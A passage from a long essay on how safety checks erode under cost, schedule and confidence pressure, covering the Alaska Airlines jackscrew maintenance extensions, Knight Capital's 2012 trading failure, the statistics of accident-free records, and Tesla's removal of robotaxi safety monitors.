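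The shortage of money and staff at the FAA is better documented. In November 1999, less than three months before the crash, a supervisor in the FAA's Seattle office warned in a memo that the office had too few inspectors to do its work. It had rushed some approvals "at the eleventh hour", and the supervisor warned of a higher risk of accidents at Alaska Airlines. A shortage recorded in 1999 does not explain the approvals of 1996, though the NTSB concluded that the FAA's surveillance had been deficient for at least several years. An outside gate holder is also a human check, and tight budgets can weaken it in the same way.

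#### A change of grease

In 1997 the airline also bypassed one of its own gates. It wanted to use fewer kinds of grease across its fleet, so it switched to a new grease for the jackscrews. The internal form for the change lacked several required signatures, and the board that had to approve the change never did. The manufacturer had no technical objection but warned that it could not yet verify how the grease would perform and that the airline was responsible for monitoring it. The airline collected no specific data on the grease's performance.

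The FAA received notice of the change in a monthly batch of paperwork. Its inspector later explained that such changes counted as accepted unless the FAA objected, and doubted that anyone there had noticed this one.

Laboratory tests later ruled out the new grease as a factor in the crash, but changing the grease was still a bad decision on the evidence available in 1997. The airline had just lengthened the lubrication interval, presumably because the old grease had lasted well. It then replaced that grease, so its record no longer applied to what was on the jackscrew. The same problem arises when the warehouse robot's software changes after the trial.

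### What changed after the crash

The FAA reversed both extensions within months, requiring lubrication every 650 hours and a wear check every 2,000 hours. The NTSB also asked the FAA to make airlines submit technical data for each change to a maintenance task that could affect a critical component, and to get written approval before making the change.

The FAA's current guidance, by contrast, excludes many critical tasks from interval changes and lets airlines change other intervals before the FAA acts. It calls for much better evidence than Alaska Airlines offered in 1996. An airline following it would have needed to examine actual wear or test the longer lubrication interval. The FAA had used the previous version since 1978 and asked an advisory committee to review it after another NTSB recommendation in 2009.

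However, an airline that adopts a manufacturer's new interval can do a shorter analysis, because the FAA assumes that the manufacturer has already justified the interval for the worldwide fleet. This looks like a weakness, since that assumption was wrong for Alaska's jackscrews. The FAA says that changes to safety tasks may need a fuller analysis, but the airline has to judge when.

A rule that limits each increase separately can also let small increases add up to a large one. Under Alaska's programme before the crash, the airline could lengthen a routine check interval by up to 10% at a time without FAA approval, provided it had data to show on request. Eight increases of 10% would more than double the interval. A 10% limit measured from the original interval would have prevented any further increase after the first full step.

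### Machines that take over the inspection

Automation gives airlines new ways to reduce human checks. Condition monitoring uses sensors to record measurements such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and software that checks the readings for signs of wear. Mechanics can then act on the readings instead of opening up the part on a fixed date. A drone can photograph the outside of a parked aircraft, so nobody has to climb up to look for dents or lightning damage. Inspectors examine the inside of an engine with a borescope, a thin camera on a tube, and image-recognition software can mark possible cracks on the blades.

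These tools could make some checks better as well as cheaper. An airline that refused them to protect the human check on jackscrew wear, for example, would be keeping a poor measurement. The NTSB found that the hand measurement could be off by as much as 0.030 inches, when the limit for the part was 0.040. Mechanics also had to lubricate the jackscrew through a small opening, where their own hands blocked the view. After the crash, a national laboratory began work on X-ray and ultrasonic tools that would show the threads directly.

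The difficulty comes when the airline wants to remove the person. With borescope software, the inspector at first looks at every image, and the software only adds marks. Next, the inspector looks only at the images the software has marked. This saves most of the labour, but the airline loses its easiest way of counting the cracks the software misses, much as the warehouse lost its count of stops.

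Cost pressure can favor a less reliable inspection. Suppose software could do the $500 inspection for $50 but missed one in ten of the dangerous defects that the inspector would have found. The airline would save $450 per inspection, and the misses would cost it an average of $250. The software would save the airline money overall unless it missed more than 18% of those defects. This is why the pass mark for a safety check can't be based on what saves the airline money. The FAA lets airlines set reliability targets to suit their economic goals, but it never treats a failure that directly affects safety as acceptable.

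Such a pass mark would also be hard to test in ordinary service. At one dangerous defect in 20,000 inspections, collecting 100 defects would take about 2 million inspections, or 10,000 years at the manager's rate. The airline has to test the software on images of known damage from many fleets instead. Even then, if the software misses 10 of 100 defects, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

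An airline can inspect more often when inspections are cheap. If each inspection catches 90% of defects and the misses are independent, two inspections catch 99%. According to the NTSB, standard practice is to allow for two inspections before a part is likely to fail, so that the second can catch what the first missed. But software that overlooks a certain kind of crack today will probably overlook it again next month. Two people can also tend to miss the same defects, but two runs of the same program almost certainly will. The second inspection therefore adds much less than the calculation suggests, unless a person or a different program does it.

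### What the FAA and EASA require

In the United States, an airline can use monitoring to cut a human check in two ways. The direct way is to have the monitoring system take over a scheduled task. This needs the FAA's authorisation and is not allowed for Required Inspection Items. US rules also bar production managers from overruling the inspectors of those items. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make jackscrew lubrication a Required Inspection Item, because a single technician could do the job and sign it off without anyone else checking it.

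An airline can also reduce human checks indirectly, through its reliability programme. The FAA lists aircraft and engine health monitoring among the data that such a programme can use. The airline can therefore keep the human check on its schedule but use monitoring data to help justify a longer interval, and it can make the change without prior approval if the task isn't off limits. It should still meet the same standards of evidence, and the FAA recommends that it discuss significant changes first. But doubling the interval removes half of the inspections, and the gate is lighter than for the direct route.

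In Europe, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) describes three levels in the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, on which it took comments until 12 August 2026. The examples here apply them to a borescope:

| Level | EASA's description | What it could mean for a borescope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistance to a human | The software marks possible cracks, and the inspector examines every image. |
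| 2 | Cooperation and collaboration between human and AI | The software and the inspector divide the images between them. |
| 3 | Advanced automation, with the human remote or absent | The software clears the engine, and no inspector looks. |

The levels define the stages, but they do not supply a pass mark for moving a particular inspection from one level to the next.

EASA has also begun to write rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal on AI trustworthiness that covers assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The consultation ran for three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025), and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each part of aviation. Proposals and concept papers don't bind airlines,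 so an airline that wants to drop an inspection still needs approval under the existing maintenance rules.

EASA expects its proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety and make the industry more efficient. For an inspection, maintaining safety would presumably mean that the AI has to catch at least as much as the inspector does, which would first require measuring how much the inspector catches. The NTSB did that kind of study for the jackscrew only after the crash.

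An outsider would struggle to find out whether an airline had weakened its criteria for automated inspection. Under a reliability programme, the airline's own board approves the changes, and the reports go to its senior managers and the local FAA office. The public learned about Alaska's intervals because an aircraft crashed, and even then investigators could not find out what had justified three of the lubrication extensions. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that criteria had held. It would be slightly stronger evidence that they had not weakened enough to cause accidents soon afterwards, because investigators would probably have traced some of those accidents to the missing inspection. But Alaska flew on its longest intervals for more than three years before the crash, and for most of that time its accident record would have shown no sign of the problem.

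## Schedule pressure: software release in algorithmic trading

Alaska's longer intervals took years to lead to a crash, but a trading firm that releases faulty software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a single morning. Trading is also a good place to look for schedule pressure, because firms often have to release software by a particular day to keep up with system changes that exchanges schedule.

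Suppose an exchange announces that it will open a new kind of market in eight weeks. A small trading firm plans to spend five weeks writing the software for it and three weeks testing. The exchange chose the date for its own reasons and will open the market then whether or not the firm is ready.

Writing the software takes seven weeks. Testing comes last, so it absorbs the whole delay and shrinks from 15 working days to 5. If the software has a fault that shows up on one test day in ten, the full test would find it about 79% of the time, and the short one about 41%. The software must still get through testing without a failure, but the shorter test makes that much easier.

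The firm could instead finish the tests and join two weeks late. Suppose this would cost $200,000 in lost business, while the software has a 5% chance of containing such a fault, which would cost $20 million in live trading. If the extra testing prevents an average of about $385,000 in trading losses, it saves more than the delay costs, so the firm should wait. But the manager who waits accepts a certain loss, which everyone will know was their decision, to avoid one that might never happen. About 98 times in 100, the extra tests will find no such fault, and the manager will have no evidence that the delay was worthwhile.

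### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed official account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

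Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller orders (the "children"). One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router from sending more child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which accidentally disconnected the counter from Power Peg, and did not retest Power Peg.

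In July 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced that it expected to open its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered small investors slightly better prices, on 1 August (*NYSE Euronext to Launch Retail Liquidity Program*, Mondo Visione). Knight had to change its router to take part. It planned to replace Power Peg with the new code and reuse Power Peg's flag, a setting that tells the router which function to run. A flagged order would then run the new code on updated servers but start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

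Starting on Friday 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened on Wednesday 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff generally did not review when they arrived.

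When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and, without a working counter, kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Senior staff saw large positions building, but no automatic limit stopped the orders.

The technology team had to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is a sensible first move when the previous version works. Here the previous version was the problem, so flagged orders started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

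In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led Knight to make more than 4 million trades, totaling more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. Within a week, it gave six investors most of the company in exchange for $400 million, according to Financial Advisor's *BATS Plans Retail Stock Program to Rival NYSE Initiative*.

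### Stages without gates

Knight installed the new code in stages, starting with a few servers, as a careful firm would. But it did not have to verify anything before moving on to the next servers. The rollout had no criterion for proceeding and no gate holder, so the stages determined only when each server received the code.

As a simple gate, someone other than the installer could have compared the files on the finished servers with the new version after each day's work. On the last day, they would have found seven matches instead of eight. They could also have sent each server a flagged order for 100 shares in a test environment and checked that the router stopped at 100. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the accident.

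The check would have had to cover every server. Seven correct installations are good evidence that the new code works, but almost no evidence about an eighth server running different software. Suppose Knight had sent flagged orders to one server for a week, then added another server each week as long as nothing went wrong. If the missed server came last, the rollout would have passed seven times and then failed in the same way.

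The days between the first installation and the launch probably did not provide much evidence either, because the NYSE's programme had not opened and the updated servers were presumably handling ordinary orders without the flag. Knight could check that the new code did not disturb its existing business, but not how the router would treat the new orders. The router first handled those orders in live trading on 1 August, on all eight servers.

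The exchange's own launch had a similar weakness. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) quotes the finance professor James Angel as saying that exchanges typically start new trading platforms with a few test stocks, but that this one opened for all stocks. NYSE officials replied that they had told firms to use only a few specific stocks at first. Knight's router still traded 154 stocks, so the instruction evidently did not limit it.

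Knight also lacked a clear rule for reversal, that is, for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe a firm that acted much earlier. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables through which Tyler Capital, a London trading firm, monitored its algorithm in Illinois. The algorithm could still trade, and staff had a slower manual tool for watching it. The head of trading shut it down anyway, before the firm had lost any money, because staff could no longer monitor it well enough.

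The shutdown took almost 30 minutes, though, which would have cost about $300 million at Knight's rate of loss. Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a critical failure, but they conclude that human procedures need automatic backup at this speed.

### Did the deadline cause the failure?

The SEC approved the NYSE's programme on 3 July, 29 days before its launch. Computerwoche's *Software Testing Lessons Learned From Knight Capital Fiasco* describes trading firms as having to "scramble", although it misdates the approval to early June and so gives them about a month and a half. Christopher Nagy, an adviser to trading firms, told Gandel that exchanges needed to make changes more slowly so that people had time to test. By early August, the NYSE had made 35 changes to its trading rules that year, and its rival Nasdaq had made 93.

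These commentators infer haste from the dates, not from anything they report about Knight's engineers. The SEC found that the programme had a scheduled launch date, that Knight changed its router to take part, and that installation began five days before the launch. It did not find that Knight ran out of time, shortened a test or skipped a check it would normally have made.

Knight also had warning before the approval. The NYSE had filed its proposal on 19 October 2011, more than nine months before the launch, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012). Knight's general counsel objected to the proposal in a letter dated 7 March 2012, which The TRADE quotes. NYSE officials told Gandel that several firms, including Knight, had successfully tested the system earlier in the year. Knight's rivals faced the same launch date and do not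 appear to have had similar trouble.

None of this rules out haste. Knight opposed the programme and may have put off the serious work until it knew the SEC would approve the plan. Its rivals may have been just as rushed but luckier. But the new code worked on all seven servers that had it, so more time to test it would not have helped unless someone had also run the tests on the eighth server.

The other explanation is that Knight lacked the necessary controls whatever the date. Many of its failures came long before the launch:

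| What Knight did or failed to do | When | Could the launch date explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Left Power Peg on its servers | 2003 | No |
| Moved the counter without retesting Power Peg | 2005 | No |
| Assessed its controls without considering a router malfunction | 2011 | No, the first assessment came before the NYSE's proposal |
| Made only narrow fixes after another trading error | October 2011 | Very unlikely |
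| Reused Power Peg's flag | 2012 | Possibly, if it saved work |
| Missed a server | July 2012 | Possibly |
| Had no second technician check the rollout | July 2012 | Unlikely, since no procedure required it |
| Overlooked the 97 emails | 1 August 2012 | Unlikely, since they were not set up as alerts |

In October 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders before one of them did so ten months later.

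*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a post on jrvarma.in, calls the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure and the missing review of 2012 perhaps the least serious. It also criticises the SEC for expecting controls inside the router when other systems had already checked the incoming orders, and compares this to requiring the customer's password again in every part of a program. The comparison is poor because the router created new orders that no earlier check had seen.

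The missing controls explain the failure better than the deadline does. With another month and the same procedures, Knight would probably still have left the old software on the eighth server, because nobody was assigned to check it. A second technician would probably have found the mistake in minutes, even under the same deadline. Knight is therefore a weak example of schedule pressure weakening a gate, because the firm had almost no gate in place.

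Schedule pressure could still have contributed gradually. Other groups at Knight had written deployment procedures, but the router's developers did not, and a team that always has another release due may never find time to write them. This explanation is plausible, but the SEC did not investigate it.

The SEC had little reason to discuss whether Knight Capital rushed its release. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a web engineer's post on Kitchen Soap, argues that the SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and that listing what people failed to do cannot explain why they acted as they did. For example, the SEC says that Knight wanted to use the counter in another application in 2005, but not why nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. The engineer asks whether anyone would think Knight so imprudent if the same mistakes had cost it $1,000.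 Electronic trading also had no independent investigator like the NTSB. The SEC's silence about haste is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

Min and Borch offer a third explanation, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however well people manage them, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Min and Borch think automated markets are like this. The theory helps explain why one missed server could do so much damage so quickly. It explains the mistake itself less convincingly, since a person can compare the software on eight servers without understanding the whole market.

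Joining late would probably have cost Knight very little. The entire NYSE programme handled almost 2.7 million shares on 9 August, according to Financial Advisor. That is less than 1% of the number Knight had traded by mistake. But Knight could not have known this in July. The NYSE wanted the programme to win back trading it had lost to Knight and others, so Knight had a commercial reason to join on the first day.

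### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that they released algorithms slowly, in phases and with considerable scrutiny. It cites as good practice firms that began with small pilot trades and studied the results closely. When firms moved an algorithm that had run for years in one market into another, they reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one, so the old approval did not carry over to new operating conditions.

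Most of the firms had documented deployment procedures. Those that did not were often also unclear about who was responsible for key steps. Knight's router team also lacked documented deployment procedures in 2012. Some firms ran simulations that were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Others tested their algorithms without a formal testing policy. Such a firm can cut a three-week test to one week without breaking any rule, and an auditor would have no planned length to compare it with.

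The FCA rarely says how many firms had each problem, and in a sample of ten, "some" could mean two or five. It also relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents and data, and on meetings. These sources are better evidence of how a firm intends to release software than of what it does in the last week before a launch. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA confirmed that it had used attestations, or formal assurances of progress, with two firms and had made no further data requests since completing the review.

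The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors in the EU, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026. The briefing draws on a joint 2024 exercise on pre-trade controls, the checks an order must pass before it leaves the firm. Most firms had built these controls into their trading, but ESMA found that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The scope, frequency and intensity of testing also varied widely. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a firm with simple algorithms needs less testing.

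ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. Knight's counter did this for Power Peg until 2005. ESMA also expects a new test after any material change, such as a change to how an algorithm splits orders. Knight's 2005 change would probably have qualified, but to retest Power Peg, someone would have had to remember that it was still on the servers. A firm that tests only the algorithms it uses can easily miss abandoned code that it has not deleted.

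Software can drift too, and ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. As with maintenance intervals, a firm can prevent this by measuring total change from a fixed point, which for software is the last version it fully tested.

Neither supervisor reports whether firms cut tests short to meet a launch date. To find out, a supervisor could ask each firm for the planned and actual length of every test over a year, along with the software's release deadline. If firms shorten tests more often when an exchange sets the deadline than when they set it themselves, that would be much better evidence of schedule pressure than the Knight case.

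## Confidence pressure: what a record without accidents shows

A firm can run every test at full length and still misread the result. Confidence pressure usually takes the form of a short argument that the next stage is safe because nothing serious has gone wrong so far. In full, the argument has four premises.

1. The organisation defined incidents fairly and counted all of them.
2. The record is long enough to reveal the kind of harm in question.
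3. The system has not changed since it produced the record.
4. The next stage resembles the last one.
5. So the next stage is safe.

A record can stay free of accidents even if any of the premises is false. The premise about the record's length is the easiest to check, because this takes only arithmetic.

### The rule of three

A hypothetical clinic lets an AI renew prescriptions. A doctor reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients and finds no dangerous errors. How high could the true rate of such errors still be?

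If the AI makes a dangerous error with probability p for each patient, and the patients are independent of one another, the chance of n patients in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 250 patients and an error rate of 2%, that chance is about 0.6%, so the doctor would almost certainly have seen an error. At 1% it is about 8%, which is unlikely but hardly astonishing. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a chance of exactly 5%:

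(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 patients it gives 3/250, or 1.2%. At the usual level of confidence, the record can't rule out rates of dangerous error below about 1.2%, though the AI may well endanger no one. If the clinic renews 10,000 prescriptions a year, a 1.2% rate would mean 120 dangerous errors.

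The rule also gives the number of cases needed to show that an error rate is below a target. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 cases without an error, twelve times as many as it has. If the doctor finds one error, the clinic needs about 4,700 cases in total, and if the doctor finds two, about 6,300.

These figures hold only if the cases are independent and representative. If all 250 patients were renewing the same blood pressure drug, the record would provide very little evidence about insulin.

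### Road deaths and the trouble with rare harm

Road deaths are so rare per mile that it takes a very long record to show driverless cars are safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The death rate varies from year to year, but this changes the required distance little. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would be 250 million miles.

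That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If a company wanted to measure its cars' death rate to within 20%, and the rate was the same as for human drivers, it would have to record about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Safer cars would need even more miles to reach that precision, because deaths would be rarer.

Paddock also warned, in a statement quoted in Fortune (2016), that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. By the rule of three, the death rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles after 10 million miles without a death, more than 27 times the human rate.

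A company can get an answer much sooner if it counts crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested this because seat belts and air bags will still keep most crashes from being fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that it would take about a million miles. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or perhaps 382 if unreported ones are included, so the requirement is between 0.8 and 1.6 million miles without a crash. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries, as long as the cars have none.

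This is a sensible suggestion, but it assumes that a machine's crashes are about as deadly as a person's. A car that never scrapes a kerb but sometimes fails to see pedestrians at night would have a low crash rate and a high death rate. A high crash count can therefore show fairly early that a system is unsafe, but a low count is only partial evidence that it causes few deaths.

### Passing on the tenth try

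A long enough record can still mislead if the organisation had several chances to produce it. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, and the organisation can take it up to ten times, changing the software after each failure. If the changes don't make the system any safer and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all ten times is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the unsafe system has about a 40% chance of passing.

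Nobody has changed the pass mark or shortened the test, and the company can truthfully announce that its system passed. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system at 5%, each of the ten tests could have only about a 0.5% chance of doing so. If the test allows no errors and the target is an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each test would need about 5,300 cases without an error instead of 3,000.

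A gate that requires a clean streak has the same weakness. Suppose the warehouse requires 3,000 trips in a row without a dangerous move, and restarts the count after each dangerous move. A robot that makes one dangerous move per 1,000 trips on average has only a 5% chance of getting through any given 3,000 trips without one. But with unlimited restarts, it will pass after about 19,000 trips on average, or 96 nights.

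Retesting is often legitimate, because engineers find faults and fix them. A firm that could never retest would have to abandon a good system over one mistake. The gate holder can allow retests but ask for the results of every attempt, and for proof that the fault occurred on the old version and does not occur on the new one. Without that proof, a tenth attempt is mostly another chance to pass by luck.

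### Evidence about an older version or an easier stage

The safety record from before a real fix applies to the old version, just as Alaska Airlines' record from before its change of grease applied to the old grease. If a fleet drives a million miles without an accident on ten versions of its software, each version has driven only about 100,000 of them. The whole record puts an upper bound on the accident rate of one per 333,000 miles, but the current version's miles alone give a bound of only one per 33,000.

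Counting only the latest 100,000 miles would usually be too strict, because most of the code carries over and a firm that discarded its evidence at every update would never finish testing. Counting the full million is too generous if an update changed how the car recognises pedestrians. The firm needs some evidence to justify a figure between the two, such as results from running the new version through recorded road situations. It should also decide in advance which changes restart the count.

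The next stage can also differ from the last simply because it no longer has a human monitor. If monitors prevented four out of every five crashes, a million miles without a crash show only that the cars and monitors together crash less than once per 333,000 miles. The cars alone could crash five times as often, or once per 67,000 miles. The company can correct for this if it counts each time a monitor steps in, which a count of crashes leaves out.

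### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure, so it ought to worry people. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations instead count near misses as successes and then feel safer.

In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded. In a later experiment, all participants saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph of near-miss information. That group was more willing to choose the riskier option. The missions were imaginary, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real company.

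The researchers distinguish between the risk people feel and the risk they calculate. They found that after escaping harm, people could feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Taking more risk could be rational if the escape were evidence that harm is unlikely, but a manager may know the right probability and still be too relaxed about it. This is a good reason to fix the pass mark before the trial, so that it doesn't depend on how anyone feels afterwards.

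Near misses are also useful data. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a blind corner too fast ten times in 8,000 trips, and a packer is standing behind the corner one time in 50. There is then an 82% chance that nobody gets hurt. If nobody does, a manager who counts only injuries can put an upper bound on the injury rate of one per 2,700 trips. By counting the fast corners, the manager can estimate one injury of this kind per 40,000 trips, with an upper bound of about one per 24,000. The manager also learns what to fix, and in this case can draw a much more favourable conclusion than the lack of injuries alone would support.

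### Tesla removes its safety monitors

Tesla opened a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. At first, an employee sat in the front of each car as a safety monitor and could step in if something looked wrong. Fortune (2025) observed a month later that the business would work only once the cars ran without these monitors.

Tesla began removing monitors from its cars on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. It first put the monitors in a car that followed behind, and later relied on staff who could occasionally take control remotely (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In March, only one car at a time drove without supervision, in a small part of Austin, while about 35 others still carried monitors (Electrek, 2026). By August,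 the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

By January, Tesla's cars had been in 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with monitors aboard, or one per 57,000 miles (Fortune, 2026). Tesla's own benchmark for an average driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla because people don't report every minor scrape, but it is also somewhat generous because the monitors presumably prevented some crashes.

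So the removal itself is not a simple case of a company overrating a spotless record. Outsiders can't tell what evidence Tesla relied on, because it has not disclosed detailed safety data or how often people had to take over (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Confidence pressure is easier to see in what Tesla said about the months that followed.

#### What 380,000 miles can show

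On 22 July 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". He concluded that cameras alone are enough for safe driving, without the laser and radar sensors that other companies use (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later, Tesla announced that it had reached one million unsupervised miles.

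Taken at face value, 380,000 miles without an event give an upper bound on the event rate of one per 127,000 miles, and a million give one per 333,000. How safe that is depends on what counts as an event. This table uses RAND's rates for human drivers to show how often a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would produce a clean record by chance.

| If a "notable incident" means | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Chance of none in 1 million miles | Clean miles needed to show the fleet is no worse |
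|---|---|---|---|
| A reported crash | 49% | 15% | 1.6 million |
| A reported injury | 75% | 46% | 3.9 million |
| A death | 99.6% | 98.9% | 275 million |

An average human driver would thus have had about an even chance of matching Tesla's July record on crashes. The record is consistent with both a very safe system and one slightly less safe than human drivers. RAND's rates are national averages for all kinds of road, so they allow only a rough comparison with taxis in a few cities.

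#### What "notable" leaves out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. From these reports, Motorhead counted 24 crashes of Tesla's driverless taxis from May to September 2026. There were three a month in May, June and July, so at least six had happened by the time Elluswamy spoke.

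Elluswamy told investors that any reports involved others hitting stationary Tesla cars. The June crashes fit this description well. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, describes two crashes from that month's filing. In Austin, an SUV hit a taxi waiting at a red light, and in Dallas, a car reversed into a parked taxi. In another June crash, an SUV backed into a taxi in a car park, though Tesla's filing is inconsistent about whether the taxi was also reversing.

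The crashes in May are harder to reconcile with his statement. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three. A truck reversed into a taxi in Austin. In Dallas, a taxi turned into a car park at 5 miles per hour and drove into a thin metal chain across the entrance. In Houston, a taxi got stuck in a dead-end street, and the employee steering it remotely hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

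It is not certain that these cars were part of the unsupervised record. *Tesla Robotaxis* (Motorhead, 2026), a post from July, reported that every car that had crashed up to then had a monitor on board, while the November count includes three driverless crashes in May. The November count is probably right, at least for Houston, because Tesla's filing listed the driver as remote. If it is right for Dallas too, Tesla caused at least two crashes in the first 380,000 miles. With two crashes instead of none, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes rises from one per 127,000 miles to one per 60,000.

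A company that doesn't publish a definition of "notable" can decide after each crash whether it counts. Neither crash hurt anyone, and it isn't absurd to call a bent bumper not notable, but by leaving such crashes out the company may also discard its most useful evidence. Another Tesla taxi had hit a chain while turning into a car park in Austin eight months earlier, so the Dallas crash suggests that the cars still had trouble seeing thin obstacles, which a count of zero notable incidents doesn't show.

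For most of the service's first year, outsiders couldn't have checked any of this. Tesla was the only company to black out the descriptions in all its crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It released them in May 2026, and they made Tesla look better than the crash count alone had. According to *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026), others caused eight of the 17 crashes, the automated system made contact with something in seven, and remote operators were driving in two.

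#### The critics' numbers

Tesla's critics also read too much into these reports. Motorhead's July post cites a "100% collision rate" for remote intervention because all three known interventions ended in a collision. But NHTSA collects reports only of crashes, so successful interventions would not appear in them. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rate.

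On the available figures, the driverless crash rate fell by more than half after July because mileage grew faster than crashes. The November post describes a surge, with nine crashes in August and six in September, and treats it as a sign of declining safety. Tesla had reported 380,000 miles on 22 July, and the fleet had nine crashes by the end of that month, or about one per 42,000 miles. Motorhead's own estimate puts the total at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, so the next 15 crashes came in about 1.6 million miles, or one per 107,000. The dates don't line up exactly, and the counts are small.

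The same post mentions a September injury that required hospitalisation. This appears to be the Dallas case in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a taxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. Counting cases like this one under a broad definition of an incident can exaggerate danger about as easily as a vague definition can hide it.

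#### The case for gradual expansion

Tesla has a good argument for expanding before it has proof. No company can collect 275 million miles with monitors in every car, and those miles would not show how the cars perform without monitors. Only unsupervised driving can provide that evidence, so it makes sense to start with so few cars that even a bad system could do little harm.

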